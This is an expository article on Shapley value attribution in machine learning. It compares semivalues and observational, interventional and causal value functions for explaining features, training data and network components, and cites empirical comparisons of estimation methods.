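# Value functions in Shapley attribution: features, training data and network components

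## The Shapley value and the function it depends on

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the players who jointly produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 within cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain together. Economists use it to share costs, and political scientists use it to measure the power of parties in a parliament. In machine learning, it is a common tool for *attribution*, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour back to its sources. Researchers use it to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, each training example to a model's accuracy, and each internal part of a neural network to the network's behaviour.

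All these uses share one formula, which requires a number for every subset of the players, representing what that subset would have achieved without the others. In a business partnership, the accounts might supply these numbers. For a trained model, somebody has to decide what it means for an input or a neuron to be missing, and several choices are defensible. That choice determines the *value function*, the rule that assigns a number to each subset. Two analysts who apply the same formula to the same model with different value functions can get different credits without either making a mistake.

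### Dividing a total

Let $N$ be a set of $n$ players. A *coalition* is any subset $S$ of $N$; its members count as present and all other players as absent. The value function $v$ gives each coalition a number $v(S)$. Game theorists usually set $v(\varnothing)=0$, so the total to divide among the players is $v(N)$. For models, $v(\varnothing)$ is often nonzero, and the total to divide is then $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the value changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, which is called $i$'s *marginal contribution* to $S$.

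A player's marginal contribution depends on who has already joined. Suppose player 1 alone earns 10, player 2 alone earns 20, and the two together earn 50. If player 1 joins first, she adds 10 and player 2 then adds 40. If player 2 joins first, he adds 20 and player 1 then adds 30. There is no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's rule averages each player's contributions over both. Player 1 gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and player 2 gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30, which add up to the 50 they earn together.

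With more players the rule is the same. Line the players up in every possible order, note what each one adds on arrival, and take the average. Many orders put the same players ahead of $i$, and grouping them together gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The players before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, out of $n!$ orders in all.

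Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, work through a three-player game. The players alone are worth 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth 25. Player 1 adds 7 in four of the six orders and 2 in the two orders where she comes last, so her share is 32/6, or about 5.33. Players 2 and 3 get 50/6 and 68/6, and the three shares add up to 25.

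The number of coalitions doubles with every new player, reaching about a million with 20 players. For larger games, researchers therefore sample random orders and average over them. The sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but more computing cannot resolve disagreements over $v$.

Voting is a clear example of how strongly the Shapley value depends on $v$, because the voting rules determine $v$ directly. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, takes a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a bill, and sets $v(S)=1$ if the parties in $S$ can pass it and 0 if they cannot. With one party of 35 seats and five of 13, the large party gets 1/3 and each small one 2/15, which is close to their shares of the seats. With two parties of 48 seats and four of one seat, each large party gets 0.3 and each one-seat party gets 0.1, ten times its share of the seats, because a large party needs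 the small parties' votes to pass a bill without the other large party. Both parliaments have six parties and the formula is the same, so the results differ only because different coalitions can win.

### What the axioms settle

Shapley did not start from the averaging rule. He started from four conditions, or *axioms*, that a fair division should meet:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)$.
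- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the core of the proof. In a game that is worth 1 when every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise, the null player axiom gives everyone outside $T$ nothing. Symmetry and efficiency then give each member of $T$ a share of $1/|T|$. Every other game is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines its shares. In the two-player case above, the 50 breaks down into 10 that needs only player 1, 20 that needs only player 2, and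 20 that needs both. Splitting the joint 20 equally gives player 1 a total of 20 and player 2 a total of 30, as before.

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a matter of fairness, and Serrano regards it as mainly a mathematical convenience. But the economist Peyton Young showed in 1985 that a single condition can replace both additivity and the null player axiom. The condition is that a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, it leads to the same formula.

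There is a strong case for the formula as a way of processing $v$. Hart (1990) notes in *Advances in Value Theory* that the usual axioms apply to large classes of games considered together. They single out a rule that turns any game into a list of shares, but they don't determine which game an analyst should put in. This is seldom a problem in economics, where the game is what is being studied. But a machine learning model takes a complete list of numbers and returns an output, whereas a value function takes a set of players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that models are not coalitional games by default, so the analyst has to construct a game from the model before applying the formula.

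Sarpong and Commey's running example is a model that multiplies its two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. If an absent input takes the value 0, the output is 0 unless both inputs are present, so each input gets a credit of 1/2. Now suppose that an absent $x_1$ takes the value 1 while an absent $x_2$ still takes the value 0. The empty coalition is still worth 0, but adding $x_2$ alone raises the output to 1, and adding $x_1$ to any coalition changes nothing. The credits are then 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Both attributions satisfy all four axioms, and both are for the same prediction of the same model.

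Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trace the trouble to there being two functions, the model $f$ and the value function $v$. Shapley's axioms are conditions on $v$. The null player axiom gives no credit to an input whose presence never changes $v$, and whether this covers an input the model never uses depends on how $v$ is constructed. People who read an attribution naturally take the axioms as conditions on $f$, so they expect any unused input to get no credit. The uniqueness theorem is correct, but it does not determine a single attribution for a model.

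### Other weights for the same contributions

A second choice, less consequential for input features but important for training data, is how much weight to give each marginal contribution. This choice arises once efficiency is no longer required. Efficiency is a natural requirement when the players are dividing money, but it matters much less when the aim is only to rank training examples by usefulness. Kwon and Zou make this argument in *Beta Shapley* (2021), pointing out that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant breaks efficiency but doesn't change the ranking.

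Dropping efficiency opens up a whole family of rules, the *semivalues*. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, proved that for a fixed set of players every semivalue has the form

$$\psi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p_{|S|}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}p_s=1,\quad p_s\ge 0.$$

A semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which a coalition's weight depends only on its size. Three semivalues recur in work on attribution. The simplest, *leave-one-out*, measures the drop in value when one player is removed from the full set. The *Banzhaf value*, which also originated in the study of voting, gives every coalition the same weight. The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight. The table applies all three to the three-player game from Rozemberczki and colleagues, which has a total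 value of 25.

| Rule | Weight of one coalition of $s$ others | Total weight of size $s$ | Credits of players 1, 2, 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $1/\bigl(n\binom{n-1}{s}\bigr)$ | $1/n$ | 5.33, 8.33, 11.33 | 25 |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{n-1}$ | $\binom{n-1}{s}/2^{n-1}$ | 5.75, 8.75, 11.75 | 26.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $s=n-1$, otherwise 0 | 1 if $s=n-1$, otherwise 0 | 2, 4, 7 | 13 |

All three rules rank the players in the same order here, but they may not in other games. Only the Shapley credits add up to 25, and Dubey and colleagues note that no other semivalue is efficient in every game.

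Every semivalue that applies consistently to games of any size can be described using random coalitions. If each of the other players joins independently with probability $t$, player $i$ adds a certain amount on average to the coalition that forms. The semivalue is the average of this amount over some distribution of $t$. Leave-one-out sets $t=1$, so all the other players are always present. Banzhaf sets $t=1/2$, and Shapley draws $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley draws $t$ from a beta distribution, whose shape the user can adjust to give small coalitions more weight.

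The differences grow with the number of players. Among 1,001 training examples, more than 99 percent of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of between 450 and 550 others. The Shapley value gives the same weight to the case where an example is added to an empty training set as to all the coalitions of exactly 500 others combined. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes data values as relative to both the utility of coalitions and the weighting of marginal contributions. Most of what follows keeps the Shapley weighting and varies $v$.

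### Features, training examples and components

Attribution research developed in three separate communities. Researchers in explainable AI study which input features drove a prediction, and those in data-centric AI study which training examples shaped the model. In mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, they study which internal components matter. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these are versions of one problem. In each case, a method assigns scores to a list of items to explain a model's output. The methods are also very similar across the three fields. They remove or alter items, follow gradients (the rates at which the output changes), or fit a simple linear model to the results. The Shapley value has a well-known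 application in each field.

| | Input features | Training examples | Network components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Pixels, words, columns of a table | Individual examples in the training set | Neurons, filters, attention heads |
| Typical $v(S)$ | The model's output for one input | The test score of a model trained on $S$ | The network's output or accuracy with $S$ intact |
| What "absent" means | The model receives some other value in that place | The example is missing and training starts afresh | The network runs with some other value in place of the component's output |
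| Well-known method | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |

The three problems differ in the row on absence. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input. A lending model that expects an income figure needs some figure, so "without income" has to mean "with a different income, or an average over many incomes". Sarpong and Commey distinguish three standard ways to fill the gap: a single fixed value, called a baseline; values drawn from the data without regard to the inputs that are present; and values drawn from the data conditional on the inputs that are present. If the features are independent of one another, the second and third methods are equivalent. Otherwise, they generally lead to different Shapley values.

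A feature can also be left out of training altogether. In the feature selection game that Rozemberczki and colleagues describe, the analyst trains a new model on each subset of features and scores its fit. This requires no filler values for the missing features, but the credits describe a collection of models, so they reveal little about how any one model made a given prediction.

A training example outside the coalition is normally left out of the training set. The remaining choices are how to train on the other examples and how to score the resulting model. Computing $v$ takes a lot of computation, because each value requires a complete training run. Network components are more like features. Later layers take a number from each neuron in the layer before, so removing a neuron means replacing its output with zero, its average output, or its output on some other input.

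Zhang and colleagues discuss an opposing view, that the three fields have gained from developing separately and should continue to do so. This view has some force for value functions. Sampling schemes and axioms transfer easily between the fields because they operate on $v$ whatever its origin, but an argument for treating absence in a particular way is harder to transfer. For example, whether a combination of input values could occur in real data is a serious question about features, but it has no obvious counterpart when the players are training examples that an engineer can delete.

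### Conditioning on a value and setting it

The choice between fillers for absent features turns on an old distinction in the study of cause and effect. Consider a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle fall, and low air pressure also brings storms. As a small causal graph, with arrows running from causes to effects:

$$\text{needle}\;\longleftarrow\;\text{air pressure}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{storm}$$

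Suppose the pressure is low on 20 percent of days, and a storm follows on half of those days and on 5 percent of the others. The needle shows the pressure correctly nine times out of ten. When someone sees a low needle, the probability of a storm is about 36 percent, because the pressure is probably low. If they instead open the case and push the needle down, the probability is 14 percent, the average across all days, because the needle's position no longer depends on the pressure and so carries no information about the weather.

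The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two. *Conditioning* on a low needle gives $P(\text{storm}\mid\text{needle low})$, the probability of a storm given that the needle is low. The probability after somebody forces the needle down is $P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{needle low}))$, where the *do-operator* marks a variable set by an outside action. Data on needles and storms are enough to estimate the first probability, but estimating the second also requires knowledge of the graph. If the arrow ran from the needle to the storm, with no common cause, the two probabilities would be equal.

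With a model, one can change either the inputs or the things in the world that they describe, a distinction Chen and colleagues draw. Typing a higher income into a loan application leaves the savings figure unchanged, but if the applicant's income really rises, her savings may well rise too. Chen and colleagues explain that changing only the model's inputs is equivalent to assuming a causal graph with no arrows between the features.

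We can now distinguish three value functions for features. The *observational* one conditions on the known features. The *interventional* one fixes the known features as inputs to the model and draws the rest independently of them. The *causal* one sets the known features in the world and lets the effects spread to other features along a causal graph. The names can be confusing because some authors use "interventional" for the causal version, and others call the observational version "conditional" and the interventional version "marginal".

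### An example with two features

The three differ even for a very small model. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standard normal features (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation 0.8. The correlation may arise because $x_1$ influences $x_2$, $x_2$ influences $x_1$, or something else influences both, and we cannot tell which from the data alone. The model is $f(x)=x_1$, which does not use $x_2$. The input to explain has $x_1=x_2=1$.

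Most of the value function is beyond dispute. With both features present the output is 1, so $v(\{1,2\})=1$. With neither present the natural value is the average output over the data, so $v(\varnothing)=0$ and there is a total of 1 to divide. With only $x_1$ present the output is again 1, whatever happens to $x_2$, so $v(\{1\})=1$. Putting these numbers into the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})\bigr]=\tfrac12\,v(\{2\}),\qquad \phi_1=1-\tfrac12\,v(\{2\}).$$

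How much of the 1 $x_2$ gets depends on $v(\{2\})$, the output to expect when $x_2=1$ is present and $x_1$ is absent. An auditor checking that a lender's model does not use a forbidden feature will want this value to be zero. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that any other value could lead the auditor to suspect a model that does not use the feature. An analyst who has to guess the model's output from $x_2$ alone will find $x_2$ quite useful and may want the credit to reflect that.

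## Observational value functions: conditioning on the known features

The observational value function treats an absent feature as one whose value is still unknown. A coalition is worth the output one should expect from the model after learning only the features in that coalition. Let $x$ be the input to explain, $X$ a random case from the data, and $\bar S$ the features outside $S$. Then

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,dx_{\bar S}.$$

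In the two-feature example, where the correlation is 0.8, the average of $x_1$ among cases with $x_2=1$ is also 0.8, so $v(\{2\})=0.8$. This gives $x_2$ a credit of 0.4 and $x_1$ a credit of 0.6. With a correlation of $\rho$, the credit of $x_2$ would be $\rho/2$, which is zero when the features are independent and approaches one half as they become identical.

SHAP, the attribution framework that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, was originally defined with the observational value function. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, note that the most common software packages have since moved to the interventional version. Even the original estimation method, Kernel SHAP, draws the absent features from the training data without regard to the known ones, which gives the observational value only if the features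 are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept the observational definition but changed the estimation method to account for dependence. They kept the definition because they wanted $v(S)$ to be as close as possible to the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and the conditional expectation is the best such guess under squared error.

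### The case for conditioning

Conditioning on the known features restricts the model's inputs to ones that could plausibly occur. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, and the known floor area is 25 square metres. Conditioning fills in one or two rooms, whereas drawing the number of rooms from the whole data set will sometimes produce a flat of that size with eight rooms. The training data contained no such homes, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

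Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, consider this the clearest reason to condition. The data manifold is the thin region of the input space where real cases lie. When features are strongly related, most combinations of individually ordinary values fall outside it. For example, combining some pixels from an image of one handwritten digit with the rest from another gives a shape that nobody would write.

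To find out how much this matters, they generated data in which they knew why each outlier was unusual. Each case had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden binary value, but in 1 percent of cases the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, identified these cases perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it gave the five largest credits to those five features. Interventional explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest, while observational explanations failed far less often. Interventional explanations fail because the calculation splices two cases together, which often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 and so creates new outliers. The test favours conditioning in one respect, because Frye and colleagues knew the exact conditional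 distributions, which analysts of real data have to estimate.

Conditioning also credits a feature for the information it carries. An ideal classifier outputs the true probability $p(y\mid x)$ of a label $y$. Averaging this output over the absent features, given the known ones, yields $p(y\mid x_S)$. The value of a coalition is then the probability of the label given only the features in that coalition. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data with a random forest that predicts LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of these forests. These values agreed with the observational attribution of the original forest.

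Because $v$ depends only on the model's behaviour on realistic inputs, two models that agree on all such inputs get the same attribution. This makes it harder to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. If the other inputs reveal a person's sex, a developer can replace a model that uses the entry for sex with one that infers it from the other inputs, and the predictions stay the same. To imitate this, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when only the entry for sex changed. The new model made the same predictions as the first for 98.5 percent of the data. Its interventional credit for sex was zero, but its observational credits remained similar to those of the first model.

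The choice can also reverse the explanation that a customer receives. Aas and colleagues explained a model of mortgage default with 28 features, all summaries of account balances and transactions. Kernel SHAP and a method that allowed for dependence agreed on features that were nearly independent of the rest, but gave very different credits to some strongly dependent ones. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most according to the second method lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP. Nobody knows the true conditional distributions in these data, so we cannot tell from this example which method came closer to the observational value. Aas and colleagues rely on simulations for that comparison.

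### Gaussian, copula and empirical estimates

The distribution of the absent features given the known ones is hard to estimate. One could average the model's output over training cases that match $x$ exactly on $S$, but with continuous features or large coalitions there are usually no exact matches. Each coalition also has its own conditional distribution, so with 14 features there are 16,382 to estimate, not counting the empty and full coalitions.

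The simplest of Aas and colleagues' methods assumes that the features jointly follow a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Given the known features, the absent ones are then also normal, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),$$

where the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ come from the training data. In the two-feature example this is $0+0.8\times 1=0.8$. For a model that isn't linear, the analyst draws many values from the conditional distribution, runs the model on each and averages the outputs.

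A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption that the features are jointly Gaussian. The method uses ranks to convert each feature to a normal scale, draws the absent values on that scale, and converts them back. Each feature can then have a distribution of any shape, but the dependence between features must still be Gaussian, so the method is a poor fit for features that tend to reach extreme values together.

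The empirical method assumes no particular distribution. It weights each training case by how closely the case resembles $x$ on the known features, then takes the absent values from the cases with the highest weights. A bandwidth controls how fast the weight falls with distance. If the bandwidth is too narrow, the estimate depends on only a few cases, and if it is very wide, the method reduces to Kernel SHAP. Close matches become scarce as more features are known, so Aas and colleagues tried using the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian method for larger ones.

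They measured the errors on simulated data, for which they could compute the true observational values. One test used ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a model whose output changes in steps. The mean absolute error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 0.526 for the copula, 0.377 for the Gaussian method, 0.307 for the empirical method and 0.199 for the combination of empirical and Gaussian. TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree-based models that supposedly captures some of the dependence, had an error of 1.181. These errors are measured against the observational values, so they don't give an analyst who wants interventional values a reason to reject Kernel SHAP.

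### Learned estimates

More flexible methods use machine learning to learn the conditional distributions, or $v$ itself. Frye and colleagues developed one method of each kind. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a short code and then reconstructs the case from it. A second encoder receives only the known features and learns to produce codes like those of the complete case. Decoding these codes gives plausible values for the absent features. One trained autoencoder works for every coalition and every model that uses the same data.

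Their other method uses no filler values. They train a *surrogate*, a new network that receives inputs with a random set of features masked and predicts the original model's output on the complete input. Under squared error, the best possible prediction is the conditional expectation, so a well-trained surrogate gives $v(S)$ in one step. The surrogate must be retrained for each model being explained, but it was more accurate than the autoencoder on all four of their data sets and needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations. On handwritten digits, its mean squared error was 0.0121, against 0.0257 for the autoencoder and 0.0448 for splicing without conditioning.

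These last errors compare the estimate of $v(S)$ with the full prediction $f(x)$, since the true $v(S)$ is unknown for real data. Even a perfect estimate leaves some error, because the known features do not fully determine the prediction. Analysts can therefore use the measure to rank methods, but usually not to judge how good the best one is. The drug survey is an exception because its ten yes-or-no features allow exact matching, which gives a minimum error of 0.0436. The surrogate reached 0.0441.

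Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared all these approaches with *separate regression*, which fits a new model for each coalition to predict $f(x)$ from the known features. In simulations with eight Gaussian features, the methods that assumed a Gaussian distribution or something close to it were usually the most accurate. Generative methods such as the autoencoder generally came next when dependence between features was low or moderate, and separate regression improved as the dependence grew. In one experiment, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 predictions, while the best separate regression took under two minutes to train and under a second to explain them all.

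The table gives errors on the same measure, along with computing times, for two real data sets. The first has seven closely correlated body measurements of abalone, a shellfish. The model being explained predicts age using projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves. The second has eleven chemical measurements of red wine, and the model is a random forest, whose output changes in steps. The last row comes from a follow-up study, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026).

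| Method | Main assumption | Abalone error | Abalone time | Wine error | Wine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Features are unrelated | 8.68 | 1 min | 0.145 | 4.0 h |
| Empirical | Training data contain similar cases | 1.54 | 4 min | 0.088 | 2.6 h |
| Gaussian | Features are jointly normal | 1.35 | 4 min | 0.118 | 4.1 h |
| Gaussian copula | Dependence is Gaussian | 1.22 | 15 min | 0.107 | 4.9 h |
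| Variational autoencoder | A network can learn the data distribution | 1.18 | 2.6 h | 0.093 | 6.2 h |
| Separate projection pursuit | $v(S)$ changes smoothly with the features | 1.17 | 2 min | 0.129 | 25 min |
| Separate random forest | Step functions approximate $v(S)$ well | 1.24 | 1.2 h | 0.071 | 9.4 h |
| Neural surrogate | One network can learn all coalitions | 1.17 | 3.9 days | 0.130 | 24 h |
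| TabPFN, separate | Pre-training carries over to new tables | 1.14 | 2 min | 0.129 | 29 min |

Assuming independence worked very badly for the abalone data, whose measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, and less badly for the wine data, where the average is 0.20. Separate regression did best when the regression had the same form as the model being explained. Olsen and colleagues recommend using a regression of that form when the distribution of the data is unknown.

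TabPFN is a *tabular foundation model*, a network trained on a very large number of tables that can make predictions for a new one without further training. Its developers trained it on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. When used, it receives the training cases as part of its input. This removes the main computational burden of separate regression, which is training thousands of models.

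On a version of the abalone data that also includes sex, TabPFN had an error 3.3 percent lower than the previous best, from an autoencoder. TabPFN took about four minutes on a GPU, while the autoencoder took almost 12 hours on a CPU. But separate projection pursuit regression had already come within half a percent of the autoencoder's error in under four minutes. In practice, TabPFN mainly helps by sparing the analyst from guessing which kind of regression will suit the model.

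TabPFN did much worse on the wine data, where its best version had an error of 0.129, against 0.071 for separate random forests, and four of its six versions did about as badly as assuming independence. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally behind the best method where it does not win. That is fair for their largest data set, where its error was 0.029 against 0.026 and it took three days instead of 35, but not for the wine data. Using TabPFN as a surrogate for all coalitions at once also failed when they marked the absent features as missing. They suspect this is because its training tables seldom had whole columns missing.

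*shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, includes many of the older estimators. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) aims to go further than TabPFN by estimating feature importance without access to the model.

### Confidence intervals

All of these methods return a number without a margin of error. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, supplies one for *global* importance, which describes a feature's role across the whole data set. The value of a coalition is now based on how well its features predict the model's output:

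$$V(S)=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-v(S;X))^2\bigr],$$

where $v(S;X)$ is the observational value for the case $X$. The Shapley values of $V$ divide the variance of the model's predictions among the features. In the two-feature example, $V(\varnothing)=-1$ and $V(\{2\})=-(1-0.8^2)=-0.36$, while both coalitions that contain $x_1$ are worth 0. This gives $x_1$ an importance of 0.68 and $x_2$ an importance of 0.32.

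Gnasso's procedure fits a copula to part of the data and uses it to estimate each feature's contribution in the remaining cases. It repeats this for every part, then takes the average contribution as the estimate and computes the standard error from the spread across cases. The squared differences must be corrected because an average over a few random draws is noisy, and squaring a noisy difference inflates it. Gnasso splits the draws into two independent halves, computes the difference from $f(X)$ with each half, and multiplies the two differences together. Because the noise in the two halves is unrelated, the inflation disappears on average.

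With 500 cases and five independent features, the 95 percent intervals contained the true importance in 91 to 96 percent of simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73 percent for one and 68 percent for the other, and larger samples did not fix this. Coverage also fell, to 80 and 88 percent, when Gnasso fitted a Gaussian copula to two features that tended to take extremely low values together. Poor coverage for correlated features is a serious limitation because they are the reason for conditioning. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso suggests reporting one importance for the cluster of features or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

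Whitehouse and colleagues construct intervals for the average absolute and average squared SHAP value under the interventional value function. Gnasso points out that the main unknown in their approach is a single regression function, whereas the observational version requires the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, for every possible coalition.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

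The main objection to conditioning is that it can give credit to features the model ignores. In the two-feature example, the model ignores $x_2$, yet $x_2$ gets 40 percent of the credit. Better estimation does not help, because this is the correct observational value. Gnasso simulated the model $f(x)=2x_1+x_3$ with a correlation of 0.8 between $x_1$ and the unused $x_2$. The observational intervals marked $x_2$ as important in all 60 repetitions, while the interventional intervals did so in 5 percent of them, about the rate expected by chance.

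For someone who wants to know what the model computes, that credit is a false positive, because changing $x_2$ while leaving $x_1$ alone would never change an output. Janzing and colleagues built a causal argument for the interventional value function on this point. The credit also depends on facts unrelated to the model. If the same model is applied to a population where the two features are uncorrelated, the credit of $x_2$ drops from 0.4 to 0. An analyst can even reduce the credit of $x_1$ by adding a column that the model ignores but that correlates with $x_1$.

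The same property explains Frye and colleagues' census result. If models that agree on the data always get the same attribution, the attribution cannot show whether a model uses sex directly or reconstructs it from other inputs. It also cannot detect strange behaviour on inputs outside the data, which matters if the model is later used on a different population.

Some users, however, want to detect indirect influence. A lender can delete sex from a model's inputs and still treat men and women differently, because occupation and working hours may reveal it. Inspecting the inputs would not reveal this. An observational attribution can still give sex some credit, as long as the auditor keeps it as a column in the data and counts it as a player. Gnasso treats the two formulations as answers to different questions, one about the information a feature carries and the other about the effect of changing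 it.

A feature can get credit because it carries information about the model's output, even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a model uses only income, and incomes differ between men and women in the data. Sex then gets credit, whether the difference comes from discrimination, working hours or how the sample was collected. Conditioning on a common effect can also create an association between two unrelated causes. An auditor who finds credit for sex learns that it helps predict the model's output. To learn why, the auditor needs causal assumptions that the joint distribution of the features does not contain.

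## Interventional value functions: setting some inputs and redrawing the rest

The interventional value function ignores what the known features reveal about the absent ones. The analyst keeps the features in the coalition at their actual values, draws the others from the data without regard to them, and averages the model's output:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]=\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}.$$

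The formula differs from the observational one only in using $p(x_{\bar S})$ instead of $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$, but it is far easier to compute because there is no conditional distribution to estimate. The analyst takes a row from the data, overwrites the features in $S$ with the values to explain, runs the model, and repeats this for other rows.

The absent features all come from the same row, so they keep their dependence on one another. Some methods draw each absent feature separately, which gives a different value function. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the model $f=x_1x_2$ and two binary features that are always equal and take the value 1 half the time. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. The average output over whole rows is 0.5, so the attributions sum to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Drawing the features separately lowers the average to 0.25, so the attributions sum to 0.75.

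A simpler version replaces the data with a single baseline $x'$, so that $v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$. Sarpong and Commey list common baselines, including all zeros, the average of the data, and a blurred copy of an image.

In the two-feature example, where $f(x)=x_1$, $v(\{2\})$ is now the average of $x_1$ over all the data, which is 0. So $x_2$ gets a credit of 0 and $x_1$ gets 1, whatever the correlation. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, that a feature that never affects the model's output is a null player in the interventional game, however the features are distributed.

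Linear models have an equally simple solution. Let $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the average of feature $j$. Then

$$v(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{j\in S}\beta_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j\mu_j.$$

When feature $i$ joins a coalition, the term $\beta_i\mu_i$ becomes $\beta_ix_i$ and nothing else changes. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same for every coalition, and so is the average:

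$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

The credit is the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean. Observational credits are harder to read. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),$$

so the credit of $x_1$ also depends on the coefficient and value of $x_2$. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, in which seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero. The observational method gave those seven features nonzero credits, and the single-baseline method gave them none.

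### The feature and the number fed to the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional expectation, which Kernel SHAP used only as an approximation, is the right value function. In their view, research on better conditional estimates, such as that of Aas and colleagues, made SHAP worse.

Their argument starts by separating a feature of the real object, $\tilde X_i$, from the number that somebody feeds into the model, $X_i$. For a loan, $\tilde X_i$ might be the applicant's income and $X_i$ the figure in the income field. The two normally agree, but a clerk can type a different figure without changing anyone's income. Each input then has a place in a short causal chain:

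$$\tilde X_i\;\longrightarrow\;X_i\;\longrightarrow\;Y=f(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

Although the real features may influence one another or share hidden causes, the model's inputs do not influence one another. $Y$ is the model's output, not the event the model predicts, so the inputs are the only direct causes of $Y$.

Now suppose someone sets the inputs in $S$ to $x_S$. This cuts the arrows that run into those inputs from the real features, and it leaves every other input as it was. The other inputs therefore keep the joint distribution they have in the data, with no conditioning on $x_S$:

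$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. Predicting the effect of an intervention usually requires knowing how the variables cause one another, as with the barometer. Here the analyst already knows enough, because the inputs cause the output by construction. The effect on the output does not depend on how income and savings affect each other in the world.

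The derivation is convincing if one accepts that an attribution should describe the effect of the inputs on the output. Janzing and colleagues' experiments provide weaker support. They used linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and compared both kinds of Shapley value with $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which they took as the true contribution. But that formula is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the interventional method was bound to do better.

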